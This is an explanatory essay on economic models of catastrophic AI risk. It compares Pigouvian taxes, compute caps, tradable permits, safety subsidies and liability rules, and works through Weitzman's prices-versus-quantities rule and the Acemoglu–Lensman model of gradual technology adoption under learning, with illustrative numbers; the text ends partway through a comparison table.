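# Taxes, Slowdowns, Safety Subsidies and Liability in Economic Models of Catastrophic AI Risk

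## Why private developers take too much risk, and the policies that could change it

Private companies now decide largely on their own how fast to build more capable AI systems, even though the work could end in disaster. Economic models of catastrophic AI risk describe this decision formally. They belong to welfare economics, which compares what people choose for themselves with what would be best for everyone their choices affect. An economist specifies what developers want, what a regulator can observe and how the danger depends on the pace of development, then derives the policy that leaves people best off. The results are theorems, or scenarios computed with plausible numbers. Because nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, there are no measurements of how well any of these policies prevents one.

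*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of possible AI taxes, defines a catastrophe as irreversible damage on a very large scale. This could happen if developers lose control of a system or if someone misuses one, for example to make a biological weapon. For most of the economics, the cause matters less than the size of the loss, its probability and who bears it.

In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou used industrial smoke to show how private and social costs can differ. A factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the dirt that settles on the neighbours, so he burns more coal than he would if he also paid for that damage. Economists now call a cost or benefit of an action an externality when it falls on people other than the one who decides. Faivre and Cen put catastrophic AI risk in the same class. Companies keep the gains from building the most capable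 systems but do not take the danger to everyone else into account when they decide what to train and release.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented to show the mechanism. A lab can speed up work on its next system. Going faster earns it $20 billion and adds 0.1 percentage points, or one chance in a thousand, to the probability of a catastrophe. Society values the loss at $100 trillion, while the lab's owners stand to lose $1 trillion, roughly what their company is worth. Multiplying each loss by the added probability gives the expected cost to society and to the owners.

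| | The lab's owners | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from going faster | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $1 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Expected cost of the added risk | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Gain minus expected cost | +$19 billion | −$80 billion |
| Largest added risk worth taking for $20 billion | 2 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points |

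So the lab goes ahead, even if its owners aren't reckless and see the danger exactly as everyone else does. They bear only a hundredth of the loss, so for the same money they would accept a hundred times as much risk as they would if they bore all of it. The externality is $99 billion, the full $100 billion less the $1 billion that the owners already count.

The example's $100 trillion loss is equivalent to about ten million deaths, with nothing added for economic damage or for future generations. This uses the value of about $10 million per life that United States agencies use when they write safety rules, which is also the starting point of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025). At that rate, sparing one person a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, more than the country's average annual output per person (around $85,000). An article in Lawfare,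 a publication on law and security, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The example therefore describes a catastrophe several times worse than that pandemic but far short of human extinction. A larger catastrophe would widen the gap between the two columns.

The owners would die in a catastrophe too, which gives them some reason to be careful and is why their column does not contain a zero. But this changes less than one might expect. Suppose 10,000 shareholders and employees each value their own life at $100 million, ten times the official figure. If they all died, that would add $1 trillion to the private loss. For $20 billion, the owners and staff would now accept 1 percentage point of added risk instead of 2, while society's limit is still 0.02 percentage points.

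A better objection is that the top row of the table assumes the lab keeps the whole benefit of going faster. Customers, patients and other companies also gain, and their gains are positive externalities. If people outside the lab gain $30 billion, society still loses $50 billion on net. If they gain more than $80 billion, the acceleration is worth having, and a government that looked only at the danger would be wrong to stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he also thinks that a commercial race can make the risks more acute. Private developers therefore do not necessarily take too much risk, but they do when the expected harm they ignore is larger than the benefit they ignore. Because a catastrophe would cause such a large loss, even a small probability of one is enough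 to make the expected harm larger.

Markets correct some dangers because people pay less for products they know are risky, which gives the makers a reason to improve them. But a catastrophe falls mostly on people who never bought anything from the lab. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to spend on safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, and that those that spend heavily may fall behind faster rivals. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence so far on how well these work in the long run.

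Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones compares rivalry between labs to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. A lab in this position expects the others to carry on if it slows down, so it sees little safety in stopping. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies describe intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. They are well placed to know that the pressure exists, but their statement does not show how much extra risk it produces.

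### Risk per month and risk over years

The example treats the danger as a single lump. Many models spread it over time instead, because a policy that delays AI changes when people face the danger as well as how much of it they face. The basic quantity is the catastrophe hazard, or hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, written H. The probability that a catastrophe happens at some point in the period is then

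1 − e^(−H),

where e is the constant 2.718.

If the hazard is 0.01 a month, H over a year is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the formula gives a catastrophe probability of about 11 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because each month's hazard counts only if no catastrophe has happened before then. The difference is negligible for small risks, so adding 0.001 to H is nearly the same as adding the lab's 0.1 percentage points to the probability. It is much larger over ten years at the same monthly hazard, when H is 1.2, which is too high to be a probability, and the probability of catastrophe is about 70 percent.

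Slowing AI development does not automatically make it safer. A monthly hazard of 0.01 for one year and a monthly hazard of 0.005 for two years both give an H of 0.12. If a government halves the hazard but doubles the time people are exposed to it, the total risk is still 11 percent, spread over a longer period.

### Four ways to change the decision

A Pigouvian tax on a risky action equals the expected harm that the action does to others, which for the lab is $99 billion. Adding the $1 billion of risk that the owners already count brings their total cost to $100 billion. Against a $20 billion gain, they face the same $80 billion shortfall as society, so they choose not to go fast, even without a ban. If the tax followed the risk, the lab would also owe less if it found a safer way to go fast. This is hard to arrange because catastrophe risk can't be measured directly. A government would have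 to tax something countable, such as compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train, study and run AI models). Faivre and Cen warn that a poor proxy leaves some harmful activity too cheap and makes some useful activity too expensive. They also distinguish harms that grow with everyday use, where a charge close to the customer makes sense, from harms that are hard to reverse, where the charge belongs nearer to development.

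With a slowdown, the government limits how much of an activity developers may do or when they may do it. It might order a pause, limit the speed of progress, or set a cap that developers cannot pay to exceed. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, discusses limits on the compute used in one training run (the long computation that produces a model) and on a company's total research compute, and prefers limits that officials can loosen or tighten as evidence comes in. In the example, the regulator would refuse the acceleration, and the lab could not pay to go ahead anyway. Whether a tax or a cap works better depends on what the regulator is unsure about.

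Liability rules determine who pays after an accident, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the two basic ones. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident always pays for the harm, while under negligence they pay only if they took less care than the courts require. Under strict liability, a company that spends x on care, and then has a probability p(x) of causing harm h, wants to minimise x + p(x)h, which is also the total cost to society. Minimising its own costs therefore leads the company to take the right amount of care, and the court needs to observe only the harm. Negligence is less effective at limiting how much of a dangerous activity a company does. A company that has met the standard of care owes nothing for the harm that remains, so it does too much of the activity. Shavell mentions research and development among the behaviours that courts would find hard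 to include in the standard, and for AI that is much of what one would want to govern.

Liability also discourages risk-taking before any harm occurs, if companies expect to pay. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) classifies it as both a way to prevent harm and a way to respond to it, because damages compensate victims and the prospect of paying them deters companies. As a deterrent, liability resembles a tax that companies owe only if harm occurs.

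The remaining instrument, a subsidy, changes how much protection people produce. For example, a safety project might cost $5 billion and reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would be worth $100 billion to society but only $1 billion to the lab's owners, so they would reject the project without a subsidy of a little over $4 billion. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Arbel proposes subsidizing safety research by redesigning research and development tax credits to reward it. Governments can also combine a subsidy with a tax. Gilson reports that Jones has suggested taxing GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs, and spending the revenue on safety research.

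### Knowledge, learning and the ability to pay

The models disagree about which of these instruments to use, and most of the disagreement comes from three assumptions. Two were already prominent in Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which compared courts with regulators on four counts: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

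One assumption is that the regulator knows both the added risk and the size of the loss, which it needs to set the $99 billion tax. If the true addition is 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1, the expected cost to society falls to $10 billion and the acceleration becomes worth having. A regulator who cannot tell one chance in a thousand from one in ten thousand therefore cannot tell whether to stop the project. Present estimates are far less precise than that. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 published AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. The developer may know more about its own system than any official does, but it may also be too optimistic, and it has a reason to withhold bad news.

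Models also differ in how society learns about the danger. Information might come with time, as scientists study existing systems, in which case a delay lets society learn more. If it comes only from building and using AI, society learns very little from a delay. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that lawmakers who respond to harm as it occurs can learn from it and adjust, whereas those who act beforehand have to predict the harm and may restrict harmless uses. Curl and Rozenshtein favour prevention where the harm is hard to undo. This is difficult for catastrophic risks, because lawmakers would learn the most from the catastrophe they need to prevent.

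Finally, the threat of damages does not fully deter an injurer that would be unable to pay them, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. The lab in the example would owe the rest of society $99 trillion, but its owners would already have lost their $1 trillion in the catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make them any more cautious. The article in Lawfare makes the general point that no single company could cover the damages from a sufficiently large disaster. A tax on expected harm avoids this problem because it comes to $99 billion and is due while the company still has the money.

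## Taxes against caps when the regulator is uncertain

A regulator can get the same result from a tax or a cap if it knows exactly what developers gain from each extra unit of risky work and how much that unit harms others. The cap forbids work beyond the best amount, and the tax makes it unprofitable. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) analyzes the case where the regulator must announce one tax rate or one limit without knowing the gains. A tax then sets the price of risky work but lets the amount vary with developers' gains, whereas a cap fixes the amount regardless of those gains.

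Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of planes. Offering a price per flight would attract the airlines that can fly most cheaply, but if the price is a little too low, too few planes arrive and the rescue fails. Ordering airlines to supply the planes is the better choice, even though it costs more than necessary.

### Weitzman's rule

Let q be the amount of risky development, for example the research compute that developers use in a year, and count money in billions of dollars. What developers gain from one more unit, their marginal private gain, is

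a + θ − cq.

The number c measures how quickly this gain shrinks as they do more. The regulator knows everything here except θ, which is zero on average and has variance σ². One more unit also does expected harm to others of

d + bq,

where b measures how quickly the harm from an extra unit grows. The best amount is where gain and harm are equal, (a − d + θ)/(b + c), but the regulator can't see θ. The best cap is therefore the average of these amounts, Q = (a − d)/(b + c). The best tax is the harm that an extra unit does at Q, which is d + bQ. Developers who face this tax expand until their marginal gain has fallen to the tax rate, and that happens at

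q = Q + θ/c.

On average they do as much under the tax as under the cap, but they do more when the work is unusually valuable and less when it isn't. This flexibility raises their expected gain by σ²/(2c), because they do the extra work when it pays most. It also raises expected harm by bσ²/(2c²), because going above Q does more damage than going equally far below it prevents. The tax payments cancel out, since the government receives what developers pay. The tax therefore beats the cap by

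σ²(c − b)/(2c²),

which is positive when c is larger than b and negative when b is larger.

Let c = 2 and let θ be +4 or −4 with equal probability, so σ² = 16. With a = 30 and d = 6, the amounts are as follows.

| | Best amount | Amount under the tax | Amount under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1, high gains | 9.33 | 10 | 8 |
| b = 1, low gains | 6.67 | 6 | 8 |
| b = 6, high gains | 3.5 | 5 | 3 |
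| b = 6, low gains | 2.5 | 1 | 3 |

When b is 1, developers overreact slightly under the tax and don't react at all under the cap. Compared with always hitting the best amount, the tax loses $0.67 billion on average and the cap loses $2.67 billion, so the tax is better by $2 billion. When b is 6, the best amount barely changes with developers' gains, but developers respond as strongly as before under the tax. The tax now loses $9 billion and the cap loses $1 billion, so the cap is better by $8 billion.

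A tax can go badly wrong when c is small. With b = 1 and c reduced from 2 to 0.5, the cap does better than the tax by $16 billion, because under a tax even a modest misjudgement of developers' gains now leads them to choose a level of activity far from the one the regulator intended. For this reason, Weitzman suspected that price controls go disastrously wrong more often than quantity controls. A lab whose returns to extra compute hardly diminish has a c close to zero.

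The formula does not include the regulator's uncertainty about harm. If an extra unit is more dangerous than expected, the tax and the cap are both too lenient, and by the same amount on average. This holds only if surprises about harm are unrelated to surprises about gains, which seems doubtful for AI. A new training method that makes compute more valuable by producing more capable systems may also make those systems more dangerous. Weitzman shows in a footnote that the tax's advantage then shrinks by the covariance of the two surprises (how strongly they move together) divided by c. In the example with b = 1, the tax loses its $2 billion advantage once each unexpected dollar of marginal gain brings 25 cents of unexpected marginal harm. Nobody has measured this relationship for AI, but it gives a reason to prefer caps even if danger grows smoothly.

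### Harm that jumps at a threshold

Suppose instead that harm grows slowly, with b = 1, until q reaches 8, and that anything beyond 8 causes a catastrophe. The harm from an extra unit then rises sharply around the threshold, as it would with a very large b. A cap of 8 keeps developers from crossing the threshold. Since 8 is now also the best amount when gains are high, the cap causes a loss only when gains are low, and its average loss is $1.33 billion. The earlier tax of 14 would let developers go to 10 when gains are high. To hold them at 8, the regulator has to raise the tax to 18, but then they do only 4 units when gains are low, although 6.67 would be best. The average loss under this tax is $5.33 billion, which is $4 billion more than under the cap. If θ had no upper limit, no tax could rule out crossing the threshold.

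But the regulator in this example knows where the threshold is. If a catastrophe costing $120 billion were instead equally likely to begin anywhere between 0 and 20 units, each extra unit would add $6 billion of expected harm, wherever developers started from. In that case b is zero, and the tax does better than the cap by $4 billion. A danger threshold therefore favours a cap only if the regulator has some idea where it is. With AI, people who agree that a threshold exists may disagree widely about which systems would cross it.

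A cap can be the best policy for a regulator who wants to guard against the worst case, even one who doesn't know of any threshold. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, which reuses Weitzman's title, models a regulator who knows the average harm per unit but not which users cause it. The best policy is a simple cap, even though the regulator may use any schedule of charges, including rates that rise with use. Under a tax, the keenest users still consume the most, and in the worst case they are also the ones who do the harm. If the regulator knows that keen users do less harm than others, a uniform tax becomes best. Kang's theorem is about goods in general, not AI, and it judges a policy by its worst outcome, so someone who weighs outcomes by their probability need not accept its conclusion.

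### Accumulated harm and mixed instruments

Economists have worked hardest to apply the rule to greenhouse gases. The harm these gases do depends on the stock in the atmosphere, which one year's emissions barely change. An extra tonne therefore does almost the same harm in a year of high emissions as in a year of low ones, which makes b small and favours a tax. *Taxes versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant* (Hoel and Karp, 2001) puts the ratio of the damage slope to the abatement-cost slope at no more than 0.00002. With decisions that last a year, quotas would be better than taxes only if the ratio were above 0.04, even if the regulator had to fix the whole path of the tax in advance. *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (Newell and Pizer) likewise finds that, for climate change, a price instrument brings several times the expected net benefit of a quantity instrument.

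AI risk resembles this case if the danger comes from knowledge that builds up over many years, with each year's research adding a little, but less so if one year's work can change what the best systems can do. Hoel and Karp also assume that a surprise in one year doesn't help predict the next, and they report that lasting surprises favour quotas. A discovery that makes AI research more productive lasts beyond the year it is made, so a tax set too low would let the excess accumulate. Karp and Traeger (2022) found that when innovations spread gradually, quotas can beat taxes for plausible climate parameters. Pizer also found that the possibility of a climate catastrophe strengthens the case for caps, because b is large again when damage rises steeply past some level.

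A regulator can combine a tax and a cap. In 1976 Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed permits combined with a price for exceeding them and a payment for leaving them unused. In the example with b = 6, the regulator could issue permits for 3 units, sell more at $27 billion each and pay $21 billion for each one returned. Developers with high gains would buy another half unit, and those with low gains would return half a unit. Both would end at the best amount. The loss would be zero here because θ has only two possible values. But the best hybrid can never do worse than a pure tax or a pure cap, because each is a special case of the hybrid.

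A tax rate that rises with the harm would also remove the loss in the example. Kang cites Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's objection that the case for caps depends on allowing only crude taxes. Weitzman had conceded that he compared single prices with single quantities because they are simple and common, and that there was no theoretical reason to exclude more complex schedules. Near a known catastrophe threshold, though, the regulator would not want to sell extra permits at any fixed price, so a rising tax with a hard cap on quantity fits better.

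### Caps, permits and taxes proposed for AI

Besides the limits on research compute and single training runs described earlier, felipecalerof proposes a tax that rises as a company approaches its annual research cap. The cap is for dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as losing control of a system, and the tax is for social harms that grow gradually. A company with an approved safety case could get a higher cap.

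The design is better than this argument for it. felipecalerof also stresses that nobody knows where dangerous capabilities begin, and if that uncertainty is spread evenly, the threshold argument favours a tax. One of the post's notes gives a stronger reason for the cap, which is that the companies willing to pay most for compute may also create the most risk. The post acknowledges that limits on each company do not limit the total, so research across the field could keep accelerating, and that a company might split itself up to get several allowances.

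*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* describes a simpler quantity limit, a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above a set amount of compute. Other models derive a cap from what developers learn privately about the danger, or cap the hazard itself instead of an input such as compute.

Joel Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable permits. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the compute available for all of them together and auction permits that developers could resell. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so that one with better safeguards needed fewer permits for the same run. (The similarly named Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, are concerned with energy use and with access for academics and smaller companies, not with catastrophe.)

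Trading has an advantage when labs' gains differ. Suppose four labs face independent surprises, each with a variance of 16, while b = 6 and c = 2 for the industry as a whole. Weitzman's formula for many producers then gives a tax a $1 billion advantage over separate fixed limits, because the tax moves work to the labs where it is worth most. Tradable permits do the same while fixing the total, and they beat the tax by $2 billion. The advantage of trading disappears if a surprise, such as a new training method, raises every lab's gains equally.

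Trading has a weakness, which is that it can concentrate compute. A tonne of carbon does the same harm whoever emits it, but felipecalerof points out that a calculation at a leading lab is not interchangeable with one at a start-up. If four labs each had a fixed limit of 25 units, none could do a training run of 100 units, but if the permits were tradable, one lab could buy the others' permits and do it. If danger begins at 50 units in a single run, the trade creates a risk that the fixed limits would have prevented. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows more generally that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. A permit market would therefore also need a limit on the size of single runs.

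Christoph's risk multipliers are meant to deal with such differences. But if every lab's multiplier fell by half, the industry could use twice as much compute under the same cap, which is acceptable only if evaluators can tell that the risk per unit of compute has halved. Christoph argues for regulating compute because officials can meter it, whereas judging what a model can do is subjective. Yet his multipliers depend on such judgements. He accepts that compute is not the same as harm and that developers might split their work to stay below the thresholds. He bases his scheme on the European Union's carbon market, which at first issued too many permits, so their price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and he reports that the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent, but a government could not count on a second attempt after an AI catastrophe.

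Taxing the use of AI would do less to reduce catastrophic risk. Companies often charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. felipecalerof objects that a flat token tax is poorly targeted, because catastrophic risk depends more on how capable the best models are than on how widely people use them. The tax would also cause little delay. If the cost of computing halves every year, a 10 percent tax sets developers back by about seven weeks, and a tax that doubles the price sets them back by a year. A flat charge per request could even encourage companies to build larger models that get more done with each request. A system that had escaped its developer's control would not pay the tax. A tax on training runs that rises steeply with their size would address the danger more directly, but the regulator would have to keep raising it as computing became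 cheaper.

### How well compute tracks the danger

All of these proposals treat compute as a stand-in for hazard. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends this choice on the grounds that officials can measure the compute for a training run before it starts, outsiders can verify it, and researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between compute and how well a model predicts its data. The paper accepts that compute would become a less useful measure if those relationships stopped holding. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) more cautiously calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", since compute is an imperfect guide to capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide to risk.

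Part of the problem is that developers can improve a system without training a larger model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues that the risks of powerful systems come increasingly from the software around the models and the computing power used to run them, so rules based on training compute may quickly go out of date. Efficiency gains can also weaken a tax or a cap. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a company that learns to produce the same output with half the calculations and then owes half as much under a tax on calculations. They are concerned with the economic value that escapes the tax, but the same gain would also halve the tax on a dangerous system, and would let a developer under a fixed cap build a more capable one. The regulator would have to keep tightening either policy at a rate it could only estimate.

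How much this matters depends on how the government uses the number. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 calculations to decide which developers must evaluate their models. If the threshold is somewhat wrong, some harmless models get extra tests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until agencies can evaluate systems well, and that a duty to register has little downside. It recommends careful cost-benefit analysis before governments restrict how companies deploy a model. By that standard, compute is a good enough measure of hazard for deciding whom to inspect, and probably for a blunt emergency brake, but not for setting a Pigouvian tax.

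### Taxes meant to raise money

Many proposed AI taxes do not address catastrophic risk. Faivre and Cen separate taxes that correct harmful behaviour from those that redistribute AI's gains or pay for regulators. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, for instance, would levy a one-time tax, paid in company stock, to start a public fund. Irwin and colleagues want a token tax because automation may shrink wage-tax revenue. They would exempt sales between businesses so that the tax distorts AI development as little as possible. A tax meant to correct catastrophic risk would instead have to change what developers build.

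Arguments against a revenue tax therefore do not always apply to a corrective one. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, makes the standard public-finance case that compute is an input to everything from drug discovery to weather forecasting, and that taxing inputs makes the whole economy less productive. He also cites the economist Anton Korinek's view that a compute tax would raise little money. Neither point is decisive against a tax meant to prevent a much larger loss. The $99 billion tax in the earlier example would work without raising any money, because the lab would decide not to go faster.

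Albrecht's other objections also apply here. Compute may benefit outsiders, which might justify a subsidy, and a law would have to define taxable compute so that companies couldn't avoid the tax by relabeling it. A tax in one country could also push training runs to another. A revenue tax would then lose income, but with a corrective tax the danger would continue where the regulator has no authority.

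## Gradual adoption while society waits to learn: the Acemoglu–Lensman model

A government that sets a tax or a cap once must rely on what it knows at the time. If it expects to know more later, it can start strict and relax the rules as evidence comes in, but people go without a useful technology in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how long that wait should be. They model how fast the economy adopts AI, and assume the technology improves at the same rate however few people use it. They count mass unemployment, disinformation that harms democracy and AI-aided cyberattacks as disasters, as well as loss of control and biological weapons.

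### The value of waiting before a step that is hard to undo

Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed the argument for delay for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. The OECD describes their idea as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is hard to reverse and there is something to learn in the meantime. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses the connection between this idea and the option value that other economists had found in business investment.

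Suppose a new technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, adopting it now is worth $20 billion to an industry. If it is dangerous, the industry can't reverse the adoption and loses $50 billion. Adopting now therefore has an expected value of $6 billion. Waiting a year would cost $1 billion in lost benefits but reveal whether the technology is safe. The industry would then adopt only if it is safe, which gives waiting an expected value of 0.8 × 19 = $15.2 billion. Waiting is better by $9.2 billion, even though adopting now is also worthwhile on average. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion, but it does require that the year brings information and that early adoption can't be reversed.

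### Sectors, technologies and the disaster

The model's economy has many sectors. Each uses either an old technology, which produces Q_O a year, or a new one, which produces αQ_N, where α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. Q_O grows at a rate g_O and Q_N at a faster rate g_N. People discount future output at a rate ρ, which has to be higher than g_N because otherwise the future benefits would add up to infinity.

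Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster strikes at a random date, with a hazard rate of λ a year. From then on, the new technology does damage of δQ_N a year in each sector that uses it, where δ varies by sector. In the main version of the model, δ is at least as large as α, so any sector that can return to the old technology after a disaster should do so. With probability η, a sector can't switch back, and the damage continues forever. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is secondary schools, which may be unable to get rid of language models even once it is clear that students learn less.

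Sectors can switch back to the old technology freely until a disaster happens. Only sectors using the new technology at that moment risk being unable to switch back, so a sector that stays out can still choose never to adopt it.

### What quiet years reveal

Let μ be the probability that the technology is dangerous, given that nothing has happened yet. Starting from μ₀, it falls over t quiet years to

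μ = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀).

If 200 of 1,000 possible technologies are dangerous, and each dangerous one causes a disaster at a rate of 0.1 a year, then after ten years about 74 of the dangerous ones will not have caused a disaster. Nor will the 800 safe ones. If society has seen no disaster by then, its technology is one of these 874, and the chance that it is dangerous is 74/874, or about 8.5 percent. After twenty years without a disaster, about 27 dangerous ones remain and the chance is about 3.3 percent.

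The hazard that society faces each year is μλ, which in this example falls from 2 percent at the start to 0.84 percent after ten years and 0.33 percent after twenty. These figures do not depend on how many sectors use the technology, because society learns about the danger simply by waiting.

### The damage threshold

A sector that uses the new technology this year gains αQ_N − Q_O. The price is a chance of μλη that a disaster strikes and the sector gets stuck. A yearly amount that grows at a rate g is worth 1/(ρ − g) times its first year's value today, so a stuck sector gives up old-technology output worth Q_O/(ρ − g_O). It also suffers damage in excess of what it produces, worth (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N). A sector should therefore use the new technology if

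αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

With r for the ratio Q_O/Q_N, solving for δ gives the largest damage at which adoption is still worthwhile:

L = α + (ρ − g_N) [(α − r)/(μλη) − r/(ρ − g_O)].

Sectors with δ below L should adopt, and the others should wait.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4 percent and the old technology's growth at 2 percent. The new technology starts out as good as the old one and grows at 2.6 or 3.8 percent. They set α = 1, spread δ evenly from 1 to 5, and assume that half of the sectors get stuck. The initial chance that the new technology is dangerous is 20 percent, and if it is, it causes a disaster at a rate of 0.05 a year.

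Suppose a sector produces $100 billion a year with the old technology after thirty years without a disaster. At the lower growth rate, the new technology would produce $119.7 billion, a gain of $19.7 billion a year. By then, the chance of a disaster in which the sector gets stuck is about 0.13 percent a year. If δ is 2, getting stuck would cost $13.6 trillion, so the expected loss is $17.9 billion a year and the sector should adopt the new technology. If δ is 3, the expected loss is $29.2 billion a year and the sector should wait. The gain equals the expected loss when δ is 2.16.

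### Why adoption is gradual and speeds up

The same formula gives the share of sectors that should be using the new technology at each date, provided no disaster has happened.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Adoption if it grows 2.6% a year | Adoption if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13.2% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
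| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Every sector should have adopted after about 43 years at the lower growth rate and 59 years at the higher one. Adoption is gradual because the safest sectors clear the threshold decades before the most dangerous ones. It speeds up even though μ falls more slowly over time, by almost 7 percentage points in the first decade and only 2 in the fourth, because the tolerable damage depends on the proportion by which μ falls. When μ halves, the tolerable damage roughly doubles, and with damages spread evenly, each halving brings in more sectors than the one before.

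The acceleration is less certain than the gradual start. Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper called the optimal adoption path convex, meaning that adoption accelerates, while the published version calls it "typically convex". In the *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman let sectors differ in their gains from the new technology instead of in the damage it does. Learning then tends to make adoption fast at first and slower later, at least when both technologies grow at the same rate and the chance of danger is already low. Adoption is still gradual in that case, and also when sectors differ in gains, damages and reversibility at once.

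The adoption dates are much less certain than the shape of the adoption path. Acemoglu and Lensman took the growth rates from a consultancy's forecast. They got the 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, about 10 percent, to allow for lesser misuse. The rest are round numbers they chose, and the paper's code archive lists programs and figures but no data. The dates are sensitive to these numbers. If one sector in ten got stuck instead of half, adoption would be complete after about 22 years instead of 43. The slow start comes largely from assuming that the new technology is no better than the old one at first, so early delay sacrifices no output. If it were already 20 percent more productive, the first sectors should adopt after 3 years instead of 18, though the last would still wait about 35.

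### When faster progress calls for slower adoption

A more promising technology can warrant slower adoption. In the table, adoption of the faster-improving technology is ahead only until about year 22 and then falls far behind. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a stuck sector loses more each year. And when output grows almost as fast as people discount it, most of the technology's value lies in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of it.

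The size of the effect comes from the term 1/(ρ − g_N). Damage that grows at 2.6 percent a year forever has a present value about 71 times the first year's damage, but at 3.8 percent the multiple is 500. In the sector described above, the higher rate of future growth would lower the threshold from 2.16 to 1.17 if nothing else changed. Faster growth also widens the new technology's lead over the old one, which favours adoption, and early on this can outweigh the higher damage. As g_N approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls to zero.

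The result depends on the damage being larger than what the new technology produces. When the damage is smaller, the appendix shows that faster growth speeds up adoption. A sector with smaller damage should eventually use the technology even after a disaster, so the only concern is getting stuck with it too early. If the size of the damage is unknown, any chance that it will be large lengthens the wait.

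The result also requires damage to grow with the technology. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold damage at its initial level in another check, their condition gives full adoption after about 21 years at the lower growth rate and 10 at the higher one. Faster growth now brings earlier full adoption, and the six-decade wait disappears. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that many of the dangers people fear from AI grow with its capabilities. That seems right for cyberattacks and for disinformation, which improves as language models do. It is less clear for job losses, and in any case society may get better at defending itself.

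Two other assumptions matter as much, but the appendix doesn't vary them. The first is the discount rate. If it is 6 percent instead of 4, full adoption comes after about 31 years at the lower growth rate and 24 at the higher one, so faster progress again calls for faster adoption. The second is that a stuck sector never recovers. If it could repair the damage after twenty years, the total would be worth about 20 times the first year's damage at the higher growth rate and 17 times at the lower one, so the growth rate would hardly matter. The surprising result therefore depends on harm that lasts forever and grows almost as fast as people discount it. The top of the consultancy's forecast, 3.6 percentage points of extra growth, would put g_N at 5.6 percent, and the model breaks down there because g_N exceeds the 4 percent discount rate.

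### What companies do when left alone

Companies in the model make the same calculation as society, except that they count only the damage γ that they bear themselves. They therefore adopt too early wherever γ is smaller than the full damage δ. In the paper's example γ is the square root of δ, so companies in a sector with damage of 4 bear 2. Every sector has adopted after about 31 years at the lower growth rate and about 40 years at the higher rate, which is 12 and 19 years too early, respectively. After thirty years without a disaster at the lower rate, 92 percent of sectors use the new technology when only 29 percent should.

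Even so, the first of these companies waits 18 years to adopt. Real companies have been much quicker. Gans (2024) notes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch. Either AI was more useful from the start than the example allows, or its users expect to bear much less of any damage. In the second case, the gap between the market and the optimum is wider than the example suggests.

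Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention social media, where AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. The table compares such a sector with accounting after thirty years without a disaster, using invented damage figures. Each sector would produce $100 billion with the old technology and $119.7 billion with the new one.

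| | Social media | Accounting |
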